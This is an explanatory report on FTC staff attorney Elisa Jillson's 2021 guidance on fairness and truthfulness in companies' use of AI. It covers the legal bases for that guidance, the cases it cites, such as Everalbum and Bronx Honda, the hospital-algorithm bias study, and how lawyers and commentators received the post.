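# Elisa Jillson's 2021 FTC guidance on truth, fairness and equity in AI

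## Who is Elisa Jillson, and what power does the FTC have over AI?

"Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI" is a blog post for businesses that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published on 19 April 2021. Elisa Jillson, an FTC staff attorney, wrote it (Edwards, 2021, *FTC Recommends Best Practices to Protect Against Discriminatory AI; Elisa Jillson Quoted*). Jillson told companies that a racially biased algorithm, or a false claim about what an algorithm could do, might already be illegal. She cited three existing statutes: Section 5 of the FTC Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

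The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the American economy. Up to five commissioners lead it and vote on whether to bring cases and issue rules. A permanent staff under them investigates companies, drafts complaints and writes much of the advice on the agency's website. Jillson was a member of that staff in 2021, which limits the legal weight her post could carry.

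### Jillson's work at the FTC

According to the FTC's *Speaker Bios* (2019), Jillson was an associate at the law firm Sidley Austin, then joined the FTC's Division of Enforcement and later moved to its Division of Privacy and Identity Protection. The document was a handout for a hearing on consumer privacy at which Jillson appeared.

Much of the work in the privacy division concerned health data. In May 2020 the Commission opened a ten-year review of its Health Breach Notification Rule. The published notice, *Health Breach Notification* (2020), lists Jillson as the only staff contact. The Rule applies to certain companies that store people's health records but fall outside HIPAA, the federal health privacy law that covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors. If such a company loses control of unsecured health records, it must tell the people affected within 60 days of discovering the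 breach. It must also tell the FTC and, in larger cases, the press. By 2020 the FTC had never enforced the Rule. Most companies in the market fell under HIPAA, and the agency's public list of breaches affecting 500 or more people had two entries.

In January 2021, three months before the AI post, the FTC announced a settlement with Flo Health, which makes a period and ovulation tracker with millions of users. The FTC alleged that Flo had promised to keep health data private and then passed records of users' cycles and pregnancies to outside firms, including Facebook and Google. Flo's developers had given app events names such as "R_Pregnancy_Week_Chosen", so the event alone revealed the user's condition. The Federal Register's *Flo Health, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) lists Jillson as the only FTC contact, and the FTC's signature line on the settlement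 is in Jillson's name.

In 2023 the FTC proposed amending the Health Breach Notification Rule to make clear that it covers health apps. The proposal, also titled *Health Breach Notification Rule*, lists Jillson, Ryan Mehm and Ronnie Solomon as contacts. That June, Jillson and James Trilling were the lead attorneys in a case against the genetic testing firm 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene. The FTC described it as its first case about both the privacy and the security of genetic information. It alleged that Vitagene had left nearly 2,400 health reports, and the raw genetic data of at least 227 people, in publicly accessible cloud storage. The company agreed to pay $75,000.

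A month later, Jillson (2023) drew thirteen lessons from these cases in another business post, *Protecting the privacy of health information*. Its tone is similar to that of the AI post: "Companies collecting or using health data, listen up." The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Urges Companies to Protect Sensitive Health Data* dates the post to 25 July. In January 2024 Jillson, by then a senior attorney, was the speaker in a health privacy webinar for advertising agencies, 4A's' *The Future of FTC's Privacy Regulations & Actions* (2024).

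By May 2024 Jillson had become an attorney advisor to Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, according to the speaker list for Privacy Security Academy's *Briefing with FTC Commissioner Advisors*. Holyoak, a Republican, joined the Commission in March 2024 and, according to the FTC, left in November 2025.

In April 2024 the Commission adopted the amended Health Breach Notification Rule. Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented, arguing that its new definitions covered too many apps. Later that year Holyoak also voted against the FTC's case against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. An attorney advisor serves the commissioner, so neither vote is evidence of what Jillson thought about health apps or AI.

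Jillson's practice was mainly about health privacy, and the AI post fits it better than its title suggests. The post's first example is a set of models that help hospitals allocate intensive-care beds during COVID-19, and it relies heavily on the statute that Jillson used against Flo Health.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans business practices that are deceptive or unfair. Unfairness and deception are separate violations, so the FTC can charge either one alone.

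To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also show that the deception is material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. It does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. In Flo Health, the FTC alleged that the company shared data about cycles and pregnancy despite saying it would not, which would matter to a person choosing a period tracker. All seven counts in the complaint alleged deception, four of them over false claims to comply with a transatlantic privacy framework.

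This test does not depend on the technology. In a January 2024 post on genetic data, the FTC described its case against CRI Genetics, a DNA testing firm that advertised a "patented DNA algorithm" and accuracy above 99.9%. According to the complaint, the algorithm was not patented and its results were less accurate than advertised. The FTC did not need an AI statute to bring this case, because it could compare the advertising with the facts.

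Unfairness is harder to prove. In the 1970s the FTC used the concept broadly, most famously in a proposal to restrict television advertising to children, and Congress pushed back. In 1994 it wrote a three-part test into the Act, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
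- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

In the AI post, Jillson first summarised the unfairness test as whether a practice "causes more harm than good", and then gave the full version. The summary leaves out avoidability, which is often the easiest part to prove in a case about an algorithm. If a scoring model turns down creditworthy people from one neighbourhood, losing a loan is a real injury, and applicants who never learn that a model made the decision can do nothing to avoid it. The dispute would be over benefits, because the lender will answer that the model also reduces defaults and so makes credit cheaper for everyone else.

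The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before harm occurs. Its complaint against Vitagene alleged that the company acted unfairly by rewriting its privacy policy to allow wider sharing of data it had already collected, even though Vitagene had not yet put the change into practice.

Section 45(n) also allows the Commission to consider established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding. Section 5 does not mention race, sex or discrimination, so the FTC cannot find a discriminatory algorithm unfair simply because civil rights law condemns discrimination. It can use civil rights law as supporting evidence, but it has to prove the injury, show that people could not avoid it and weigh the benefits. Jillson wrote that the ban on unfair or deceptive practices "would include the sale or use of – for example – racially biased algorithms".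 That is a defensible reading of the statute, but the FTC would have to apply the test in any actual case to reach that conclusion.

How readily the FTC uses its unfairness power depends partly on who sits on the Commission. Republican commissioners "tend to use unfairness more sparingly", according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), while deception cases remain an option. The FTC is therefore more likely to pursue an exaggerated claim about AI than a biased model whose maker made no promises about it.

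### Credit reports and lending discrimination

The other two statutes are narrower. FCRA governs reports on people that one company assembles and another uses to decide on credit, jobs, insurance, housing and similar benefits. The company that compiles the report must follow reasonable procedures to keep it accurate and must investigate when someone disputes it. A business that turns a person down because of a report must tell that person so. These duties can apply to an algorithm, for example when a data firm sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant. They generally do not apply to a score that a lender calculates only from its own dealings with a customer. FCRA does not forbid discrimination, although a person who learns of a report and corrects it may avoid a bad decision.

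ECOA applies only to credit. It forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. The FTC enforces it against lenders that are not banks, such as finance companies and car dealers, and the AI post cites the agency's case against one dealer, Bronx Honda. ECOA does not cover a biased hiring tool, so the FTC would have to use FCRA if a third party supplied the report, and Section 5 otherwise.

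Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Suppose a loan model approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants with similar repayment histories. If the lender fed race into the model, or chose postcodes because they tracked race, it treated people differently because of a protected trait, which is disparate treatment. If the lender never considered race and the gap comes from a neutral-looking input, such as years at the current address, the claim is disparate impact. That claim depends on whether the input serves a real business need and whether another model could predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap, rather than on the lender's intentions.

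Disparate impact is a more likely claim against a machine-learning model than disparate treatment, because a model can infer race from correlated data even after a developer deletes the race column. In 2021, federal regulators read ECOA to cover both. That reading is open to dispute because the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits and does not mention effects. The federal government's position shifted in 2025.

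### How the FTC brings a case, and where a staff post stands

An FTC case normally begins with a private investigation. The FTC's *Decision and Order* describes how the 1Health case followed the usual course towards a settlement. Staff in the Bureau of Consumer Protection drafted a complaint and gave the company a copy. The company then signed a consent agreement in which it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The commissioners may issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. They voted 3–0 to issue this one and accept the agreement. The public then had 30 days to comment before the Commission decided whether to make the order final.

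A final consent order has the force of law for the company that signed it. In 2023, each violation of an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $50,120, whereas the FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone. Orders can also restrict more than the conduct that led to them. The Association of National Advertisers' outline of advertising law, ANA (2025), quotes the Supreme Court's 1957 warning that violators "must expect some fencing in". Under a twenty-year order, Flo Health had to notify its users, obtain consent before sharing any more health data, and ask outside firms to destroy the health data they had received.

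If a company refuses to settle, the FTC can hold a trial before its own administrative judge or go to federal court. On 22 April 2021, three days after the AI post appeared, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets courts issue injunctions, does not let them order companies to give money back. The FTC now needs another source of authority to obtain refunds. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* against Bridge It, the company behind the Brigit app, paired Section 13(b) with Section 19 and a separate statute on online subscriptions. The FTC still takes companies to court. In July 2026 it sued the telehealth firm Hims & Hers in California, seeking the remedies named in the title of its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026).

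A staff blog post is not part of this system. The commissioners do not vote on it as they do on a rule, and the public gets no formal chance to comment beforehand. The FTC cannot charge anyone with violating the post, because a complaint has to allege a breach of a statute, rule or order. Judges owe it no deference, and a company could follow every suggestion in it and still face a case.

A broad reading of the Health Breach Notification Rule moved from opinion to binding law in stages. In the Flo Health matter, Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter argued that the Rule's plain language already covered the app. Commissioner Noah Phillips replied that the FTC had never applied the Rule that way and that the language "is not so plain". The complaint did not charge a violation of the Rule. The Commission adopted the broad reading in a formal policy statement in September 2021. It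 brought its first cases under that reading in 2023, against the discount-prescription company GoodRx and the maker of the fertility app Premom, and wrote it into the Rule in April 2024. Jillson's AI post had less formal authority than any of those steps.

Lawyers still read such posts closely. WilmerHale's *FTC Calls Out Genetic Data as an Enforcement Priority* (2024) observed that the FTC had taken to forecasting its cases through guidance, citing a May 2023 policy statement on biometric data that preceded its action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and a January 2022 guide to the health breach rule that preceded its action against GoodRx. Neither document is quite comparable to the AI post, because the Commission itself issued the biometric statement and the guide explained a binding rule. The GoodRx dates also suggest that guidance does not start a grace period. The FTC alleged that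 GoodRx disclosed users' health data between 2017 and 2020, at least a year before the guide came out, so any liability had to rest on the law as it already stood.

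## What does the 2021 post tell companies to do, and on what law does it rest?

Jillson starts from research showing that seemingly neutral technology can discriminate. The FTC post opens with models that help hospitals allocate intensive-care beds and ventilators to COVID-19 patients. She warns that if the models' data reflect racial bias in past care, tools meant to help everyone may leave patients of colour worse off. She then names the three statutes and makes seven recommendations. Some restate legal duties and others are only good practice, but she does not say which.

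The "recent study" Jillson cited for the COVID-19 example is a commentary with no new data. In *Bias at Warp Speed*, Röösli, Rice and Hernandez-Boussard (2020) argued that a model can penalise patients for existing illnesses that are more common in disadvantaged groups, even if it never uses race. They also cited a review that rated all 66 COVID-19 prediction models it examined at high or unclear risk of bias. The review used "bias" to mean faults of method, such as unrepresentative samples, rather than racial discrimination as such. The example supports a warning about what might happen. For a measured case, Jillson relied on a hospital algorithm she discussed later in the post.

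### Data, testing and outside scrutiny

The first recommendation is to start with sound data. A model trained on data that leaves out some populations may treat them worse, so companies should fill the gaps, design the model to account for the gaps, or limit where they use the model. None of the three statutes requires representative training data, so a company breaks the law only if bad data leads to something they forbid, such as credit discrimination under ECOA or a breach of FCRA's accuracy duty.

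Jillson's second recommendation is to test an algorithm for discrimination before using it and periodically afterwards. She called this "essential", although the three statutes contain no general requirement to test. In a legal dispute, however, a company that has never tested its model will struggle to support a claim that the model is fair, and a lender cannot defend itself under ECOA by saying that it never checked for discrimination.

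The third recommendation is to "embrace transparency and independence". Jillson suggested publishing independent audits and opening data or source code to outside inspection. This is the most clearly voluntary of the seven, although a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned would be deceiving its customers.

Jillson's evidence for the second and third recommendations was a study of software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes, which offer help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined the software's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk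 for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared each score with the patient's actual health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

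The developer had excluded race from the software's inputs, but the software was biased because it predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to barriers to care and patients' relations with doctors as likely reasons for the lower spending.

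To check this explanation, the researchers trained new models in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. A revised target that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

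The study is good evidence for Jillson's premise but does not fit her first recommendation very well. The hospital's data included Black patients, so a search for missing groups would not have found the fault. A test for discriminatory outcomes might have missed it too. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a company that checked the scores against spending would have found the software roughly fair. The researchers found the gap between Black and White patients only when they checked the scores against health.

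The study fits the advice on transparency better, though the data came from the developer's customer, a hospital, and the researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished. Jillson also got the order of events wrong. She wrote that the study was described at PrivacyCon 2020, the FTC's annual research conference, and "later published in Science", but *Science* published it in October 2019 and the FTC (2020) held the conference the following July.

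Jillson did not say whether the hospital software broke any law. ECOA would not apply, because the software did not make credit decisions, and FCRA probably would not cover a hospital ranking its own patients. That leaves an unfairness claim under Section 5, probably against the commercial developer, since the FTC Act generally does not cover non-profit hospitals.

### The "100% unbiased" hiring tool

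Jillson's fourth recommendation, not to exaggerate what an algorithm can do, is a legal duty. A company's claims to consumers or other businesses must be truthful and backed by evidence. In her example, an AI developer promises clients "100% unbiased hiring decisions" but has built its algorithm with data that lacked racial or gender diversity. Jillson wrote that the result may be "deception, discrimination – and an FTC law enforcement action", though deception and discrimination would need quite different proof.

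To show deception, the FTC would first have to establish what a reasonable employer would understand by "unbiased". Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would do well. The tool recommends 60 men, including 48 of the capable ones, and 40 women, including 32 of the capable ones. A capable applicant of either sex has an 80% chance of being recommended, so the developer could call the tool unbiased. But it recommends women at only two-thirds of the rate for men. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, under which the rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool would fail that rule. The developer's claim of "100%" is harder still to defend, because it allows no gap, however small,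 on whichever measure employers had in mind.

The FTC would then have to show that the claim was false or unsupported. A lack of diversity in the training data would be a reason for suspicion, but would not prove that the tool's recommendations were biased. To test for bias, the FTC could run the tool on comparable applicants. It could instead show that the developer had no reasonable basis for the promise when making it, which would not require measuring the bias.

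The FTC could easily prove materiality because it presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and an employer worried about discrimination claims might buy the tool because of that promise. The agency would not need to find a rejected applicant. It later brought a case of this kind against IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software.

However, a deception case would do little for the applicants, because the developer could delete the slogan and keep selling the same tool. If the developer retrained the tool to narrow the gap, it might have to disclose that too. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a later FTC proposal treats undisclosed adjustments for "equity" that reduce accuracy as possible deception.

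Whatever the developer had promised, an unfairness case would require evidence that the tool caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to applicants, for instance by keeping qualified women from getting interviews. Since employers make the final decision, the FTC would want records showing how often they followed the tool's recommendations. It might also have to persuade a court that job applicants count as "consumers" under the Act.

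Showing that applicants could not reasonably avoid the harm would be simpler, because they rarely know which software an employer uses and cannot choose another. Showing that the harm outweighs the benefits would probably be hardest. The developer would point to faster and cheaper hiring, and might argue that its tool was less biased than the managers it replaced. The FTC's best answer would be a version of the tool that saved employers as much money and left a smaller gap between groups of applicants.

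The legal basis for "discrimination" in Jillson's example is the unfairness test, because ECOA covers only credit and FCRA does not ban discrimination. The FTC does not enforce Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

### Truth about data, and the order to delete algorithms

The fifth recommendation is that companies tell the truth about how they use data. This too is a legal duty, because Section 5 forbids companies to mislead customers about what they do. However, Section 5 has no general rule that companies must ask customers before training a model on their data.

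Jillson gave two examples, Facebook and Everalbum, both about facial recognition. The FTC had alleged that Facebook told users they could opt in to the feature but used their photos by default. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which about 12 million people had installed.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, alleges that Everalbum launched a feature in February 2017 that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the complaint, the company turned the feature on for everyone and gave users no way to turn it off. From May 2018 it asked users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union for permission, but it asked no one else until April 2019. Meanwhile, a help page implied that face recognition ran only if the user had enabled it. Everalbum also told users that deactivating an account would delete their photos, but kept the photos indefinitely.

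The only two counts alleged that those statements, about control of face recognition and about deletion, were deceptive. The FTC also said Everalbum had taken millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public data to develop its own face recognition technology, which it then sold to businesses for security and access control. The FTC did not charge that training as a separate violation or allege that the technology was racially biased. Illinois law allowed a more direct challenge to the training. Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* describes a class action brought over it under the state's biometric privacy act, and says the parties settled in February 2021.

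The remedy was stronger than the two counts might suggest. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to destroy the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. Within 90 days, it had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users, and swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Its definition of these models makes no exception for those trained only on data from users who had agreed to face recognition. Those users had seen a pop-up about creating albums of their friends, which did not mention training a commercial product. The order also required Everalbum, from then on, to get users' express consent before using their biometric information to train face recognition.

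This is algorithm deletion, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement. It is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the technology it had built from them. Chopra wrote that the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and called it a correction to earlier settlements that had let violators keep such algorithms. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, according to Mintz (2024). Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes its later use against Kurbo, a WW app that had collected children's data.

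The Everalbum order was still a proposal when Jillson's post appeared, and the FTC finalized it in May 2021 by a 4–0 vote. The order may have changed little at the company, which had by then renamed itself Paravision and said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

The remedy became more attractive to the FTC after the *AMG* decision made refunds harder to obtain. Privacy Security Academy notes that under President Biden the agency signalled it would use deletion more. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that regulators should first ask whether deletion responds to the harm in the case and how it would affect others in the supply chain. For example, a business that had built its door locks around Paravision's software might lose them through no fault of its own.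 In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that data and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures", and Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that the FTC might stop using them.

### More good than harm, and accountability

Jillson's sixth recommendation, "Do more good than harm", puts a legal duty, the ban on unfair practices, into plain language. Her example is a model that uses consumers' race, colour, religion and sex to find those most likely to buy a product. The result could be digital redlining, in which software keeps an offer from people in certain groups, much as banks once refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods.

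She compared this to a 2019 case in which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination, alleging that it let advertisers control who saw housing adverts by traits such as race and religion. The charge relied on the Fair Housing Act, which expressly bans housing discrimination. The case illustrates the harm Jillson had in mind, but it is not a precedent for finding the same conduct unfair under Section 5.

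The full test would also produce different results for different products. If a model hides an advert for running shoes from some shoppers, they lose very little and can find the shoes elsewhere. Someone who never sees an advert for an affordable flat may lose a home without knowing it was available. The short version obscures that difference, but some readers took it as the test. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *FTC Warns of Greater Scrutiny Over Biased AI* (2021) that an unfair practice "means" one that causes more harm than good.

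The last recommendation is to "hold yourself accountable – or be ready for the FTC to do it for you". Jillson cautioned that a company that does not look for problems may face a complaint, though accountability is not a separate legal duty. She also warned lenders that a discriminatory algorithm could violate both ECOA and the FTC Act.

Her example was Bronx Honda, a New York car dealer that used no algorithm. When a dealer arranges a loan, the finance company quotes an interest rate and the dealer may add a markup. According to the complaint quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles lawsuit against car dealer alleging discriminatory pricing practices* (2020), Bronx Honda let its staff choose the markup, "limited only by any markup cap" that the finance company imposed. The FTC alleged that the dealer told salespeople to charge African-American and Hispanic customers more, and not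 to try this with non-Hispanic white customers. African-American buyers paid about $163 more in interest than similar white buyers, and Hispanic buyers about $211 more. The dealer and its general manager agreed to pay $1.5 million and to set up a fair lending programme with a cap on markups.

Jillson acknowledged that this was "human misconduct of the more prosaic variety". The case shows that the FTC will act on small price differences between racial groups. It is less useful to a lender that wants to know how the FTC would prove discrimination by a model when no manager has told anyone to charge one group more.

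### What the post leaves open

Jillson told companies to make sure that their algorithms do not discriminate, but did not say how to measure discrimination or how large a gap is acceptable. This was a serious omission, because common measures conflict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination because the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for every race. These findings could both be correct, because if the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both measures.

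A company following Jillson's advice would therefore have to choose a measure itself, without knowing whether the FTC would accept it. More practical help was available in Obermeyer's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which the FTC put on the programme of its next PrivacyCon, later in 2021.

Jillson's one-sentence account of FCRA also caused confusion. She wrote that the Act "comes into play in certain circumstances" when a company uses an algorithm to deny people jobs, housing or credit. National Law Review (2021) misread this as saying that FCRA "would prohibit algorithms that might deny housing". In fact, FCRA allows a landlord to reject a tenant because of an algorithmic score, provided that the landlord and the company behind the score meet their duties on notice, accuracy and disputes.

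The largest gap in the post is that Jillson never said whether disparate racial impact alone would violate Section 5. She opened with "neutral" technology and warned about the "well-intentioned algorithm", which suggests that a company could break the law without meaning to discriminate. For lenders, she wrote that ECOA forbids an algorithm that "results in" credit discrimination, which fits the regulators' view at the time that effects could be enough. But her example of an unfair model uses race and sex directly, and Bronx Honda allegedly singled out customers by race. The hospital software is the clearest case of a neutral-looking model with unequal results, and she did not apply the unfairness test to it.

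## How did the post fit into FTC guidance on AI, and how was it received?

Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter had argued fifteen months before Jillson's post that a biased algorithm can be an unfair practice, and she had been more open about the argument's weaknesses. She was then in the Commission's Democratic minority, but by the time Jillson's post appeared in April 2021, President Biden had made her acting chair.

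### Slaughter's speech

Slaughter (2020) delivered *Algorithms and Economic Justice* as a speech at the UCLA School of Law on 24 January 2020, giving her own views rather than the Commission's. She traced discriminatory results to four causes. One was skewed data. Amazon had trained a hiring tool on résumés that came mostly from men, and abandoned it before use because it would have discriminated against women. Another was software that draws conclusions its data cannot support, such as a product that claims to profile a job applicant's personality from a 30-second video. A third was companies' failure to test their models, which Slaughter illustrated with the hospital study that Jillson later cited.

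The remaining cause was proxy discrimination, in which a model relies on a seemingly neutral trait that predicts well partly because it correlates with race or sex. Slaughter described an experiment in which researchers ran three job adverts on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. The audience reached was 90% male for the lumber job, 85% female for the supermarket cashier job and 75% Black for the taxi job.

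Slaughter said that excluding people from an opportunity because of a protected trait "could give rise to an unfairness claim", and that the FTC should bring such claims aggressively. But she also called unfairness "an imperfect tool", because the FTC would have to consider whether people could have avoided the injury and whether benefits outweighed it, in cases where the injury from unequal outcomes might be hard to specify. Jillson's post makes the same argument but doesn't mention these difficulties.

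The speech is also more useful on testing than the post is. Jillson told companies to test for racial discrimination, but lenders cannot easily do that without knowing their customers' race, and the regulation under ECOA generally stops them from asking, except for mortgages. Slaughter pointed to an exception that lets lenders collect the information for a self-test. Very few used it, and she said she would see a lack of self-testing as "indifference to alarming credit disparities". She also wanted the FTC to start writing a rule on algorithms, under a slow procedure the agency had long tried to avoid.

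### The 2020 and 2021 posts compared

In April 2020 Andrew Smith, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, published the agency's advice to companies on the same subject. In *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Smith, 2020), he told them to be transparent, explain their decisions, make fair decisions, use sound data and models, and hold themselves accountable.

Much of Jillson's post had already appeared in earlier FTC guidance. Smith's post opened with the same hospital study, cited the same Facebook case and noted that outsiders had discovered the hospital software's bias. The two posts also gave nearly identical advice on when to test an algorithm. Smith recommended testing "both before you use it and periodically afterwards", and Jillson "both before you use it and periodically after that". Jillson's advice on data goes back further, to a 2016 FTC report that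 told companies to ask how representative their data were.

Smith wanted companies to test for "a disparate impact on a protected class", while Jillson wanted them to test that the algorithm "doesn't discriminate". Jillson never used the term "disparate impact", which Smith used four times.

Smith also explained how the FTC looks for discrimination. Staff examine a model's inputs, including stand-ins for ethnicity such as census tract, and then its outcomes, such as the price people pay for credit. If a protected group appears to do worse, they ask the usual disparate impact questions about justification and alternatives. A lender would learn more about how the agency might judge a model from that passage than from anything in Jillson's post.

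The two posts also draw on different laws. Smith wrote mostly about FCRA and ECOA. He described FCRA's duties for data vendors and landlords, and explained how specific a lender must be about its reasons for refusing credit. He gave the example of RealPage, which paid $3 million after the FTC accused it of failing to ensure that its tenant-screening reports were accurate.

Smith cited the FTC Act mainly as a ban on deception, as in the case against Ashley Madison, a dating site that lured customers with fake profiles. He cited ECOA and Title VII on discrimination. Jillson put Section 5 of the FTC Act first, gave FCRA a single sentence and applied the ban on unfair practices to the "sale or use" of racially biased algorithms. Smith's warning about bias was therefore most relevant to lenders, while Jillson's also applied to advertisers and the developers of hiring or hospital software.

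Jillson's tone was also harsher than Smith's. Smith told AI companies that thought FCRA did not apply to them to "think again", but he mostly offered things to consider, while Jillson ended with a threat of enforcement. The law firm Seyfarth's *FTC Consumer Protection Director Provides Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called Smith's post "helpful guidance", but most lawyers did not describe Jillson's post that way a year later.

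Jillson's post contained little new law. Slaughter had already made the unfairness argument, suggested a deception case against sellers of hiring tools, cited the housing case against Facebook, and used the phrase "digital redlining". The order to delete algorithms came from the Everalbum settlement. The main change was that FTC staff were now giving Slaughter's argument to businesses as practical advice. The 2021 post was vaguer on disparate impact than the post it followed.

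### The reaction in April 2021

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the post "a shot across the bow" of the AI industry in The Conversation's *FTC warns the AI industry* (2021) and said that such direct warnings were relatively rare for the FTC. In the 1990s, by contrast, the agency had left internet privacy largely to self-regulation and became more assertive only after years of lapses. Calo told Marketplace's *Well, AI got quite the talking-to this week* (2021) that his eyes were "getting bigger and bigger" as he read the post.

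Calo also asked how much to read into a blog post by one government attorney. He answered that FTC staff "generally don't go rogue", so the strong language suggested wider support inside the agency. Slaughter's speech confirms the acting chair's support, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the Commission, which had two Democrats and two Republicans in April 2021. Calo counted three Democratic appointees, including one who had not yet joined.

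Another of Calo's points is less convincing. Fierce Healthcare's *FTC issues warning using biased AI could violate consumer protection laws* quoted a tweet in which Calo saw "a shift" in the FTC's thinking and called the combination of concrete examples and repeated references to statutes "uncommon", but Smith's post also had plenty of both.

Calo did not predict a wave of cases. The FTC was short of staff, especially technologists, and the Supreme Court had just made it harder for the agency to recover money. Calo did not expect the industry to change overnight, but would have been "equally surprised" if the FTC had nothing more to say about discriminatory AI.

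Several law firms told clients to prepare for enforcement. Wiley's *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement* described the post as a roadmap to the FTC's expectations and a step toward Slaughter's priority of promoting racial equity through consumer protection. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that it "leaves no doubt" that the FTC would actively review the market for bias. But a staff post could not remove all doubt about what the Commission would do, and firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to make a warning sound urgent. Wiley's reading is better supported because it connected the post to the stated aims of Slaughter, who was running the agency.

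Others stressed continuity. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Reiterates AI Best Practices* (2021) presented the post as building on the 2020 guidance. National Law Review said the post gave companies more concrete examples of how to follow that guidance and signalled the new administration's interest in AI. Both described the content of the advice more accurately than Calo did.

Trade publications covered the post for readers in technology and health care. ITPro's *FTC warns companies to use AI responsibly* highlighted the Facebook and Everalbum cases, while Jercich's *'Hold yourself accountable' on keeping AI unbiased* summarised the recommendations for people who work with hospital software. Marketplace, a public radio programme, discussed the post alongside the European Union's draft AI law, which came out the same week and would have banned some uses of the technology.

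Over time, Jillson's post came to be treated less as one attorney's advice and more as the agency's position. In an October 2023 podcast, the law firm Holland & Knight (2023) began its account of the FTC's approach to AI with the post, calling it a "bulletin" that the FTC had issued.

### From biased tools to exaggerated claims

The FTC's next long document on AI, a June 2022 report to Congress, dealt with a different problem. Congress had asked whether AI could help combat a broad range of online harms, and the report, which the Commission sent after a 4–1 vote, warned against relying on AI as a policy solution. Commissioner Noah Phillips objected that the FTC had not consulted outside experts as Congress had asked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022). Lina Khan, who had become chair in June 2021, praised the staff's "extensive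 interviews with stakeholders".

The Commission voted on the 2022 report but not on Jillson's post. However, the report was advice to lawmakers and contained much less about companies' own legal duties. Its main author was Michael Atleson, an attorney in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices, whom Khan (2022) thanked by name in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*. Atleson later wrote the agency's best-known AI posts of 2023.

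The first of them appeared on 27 February, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Keep your AI claims in check*, Atleson (2023) called AI "a marketing term" and asked companies that used it in advertising whether they were exaggerating what their product could do, whether they could prove that it worked better than a product without AI, whether they knew its foreseeable risks, and whether it used AI at all.

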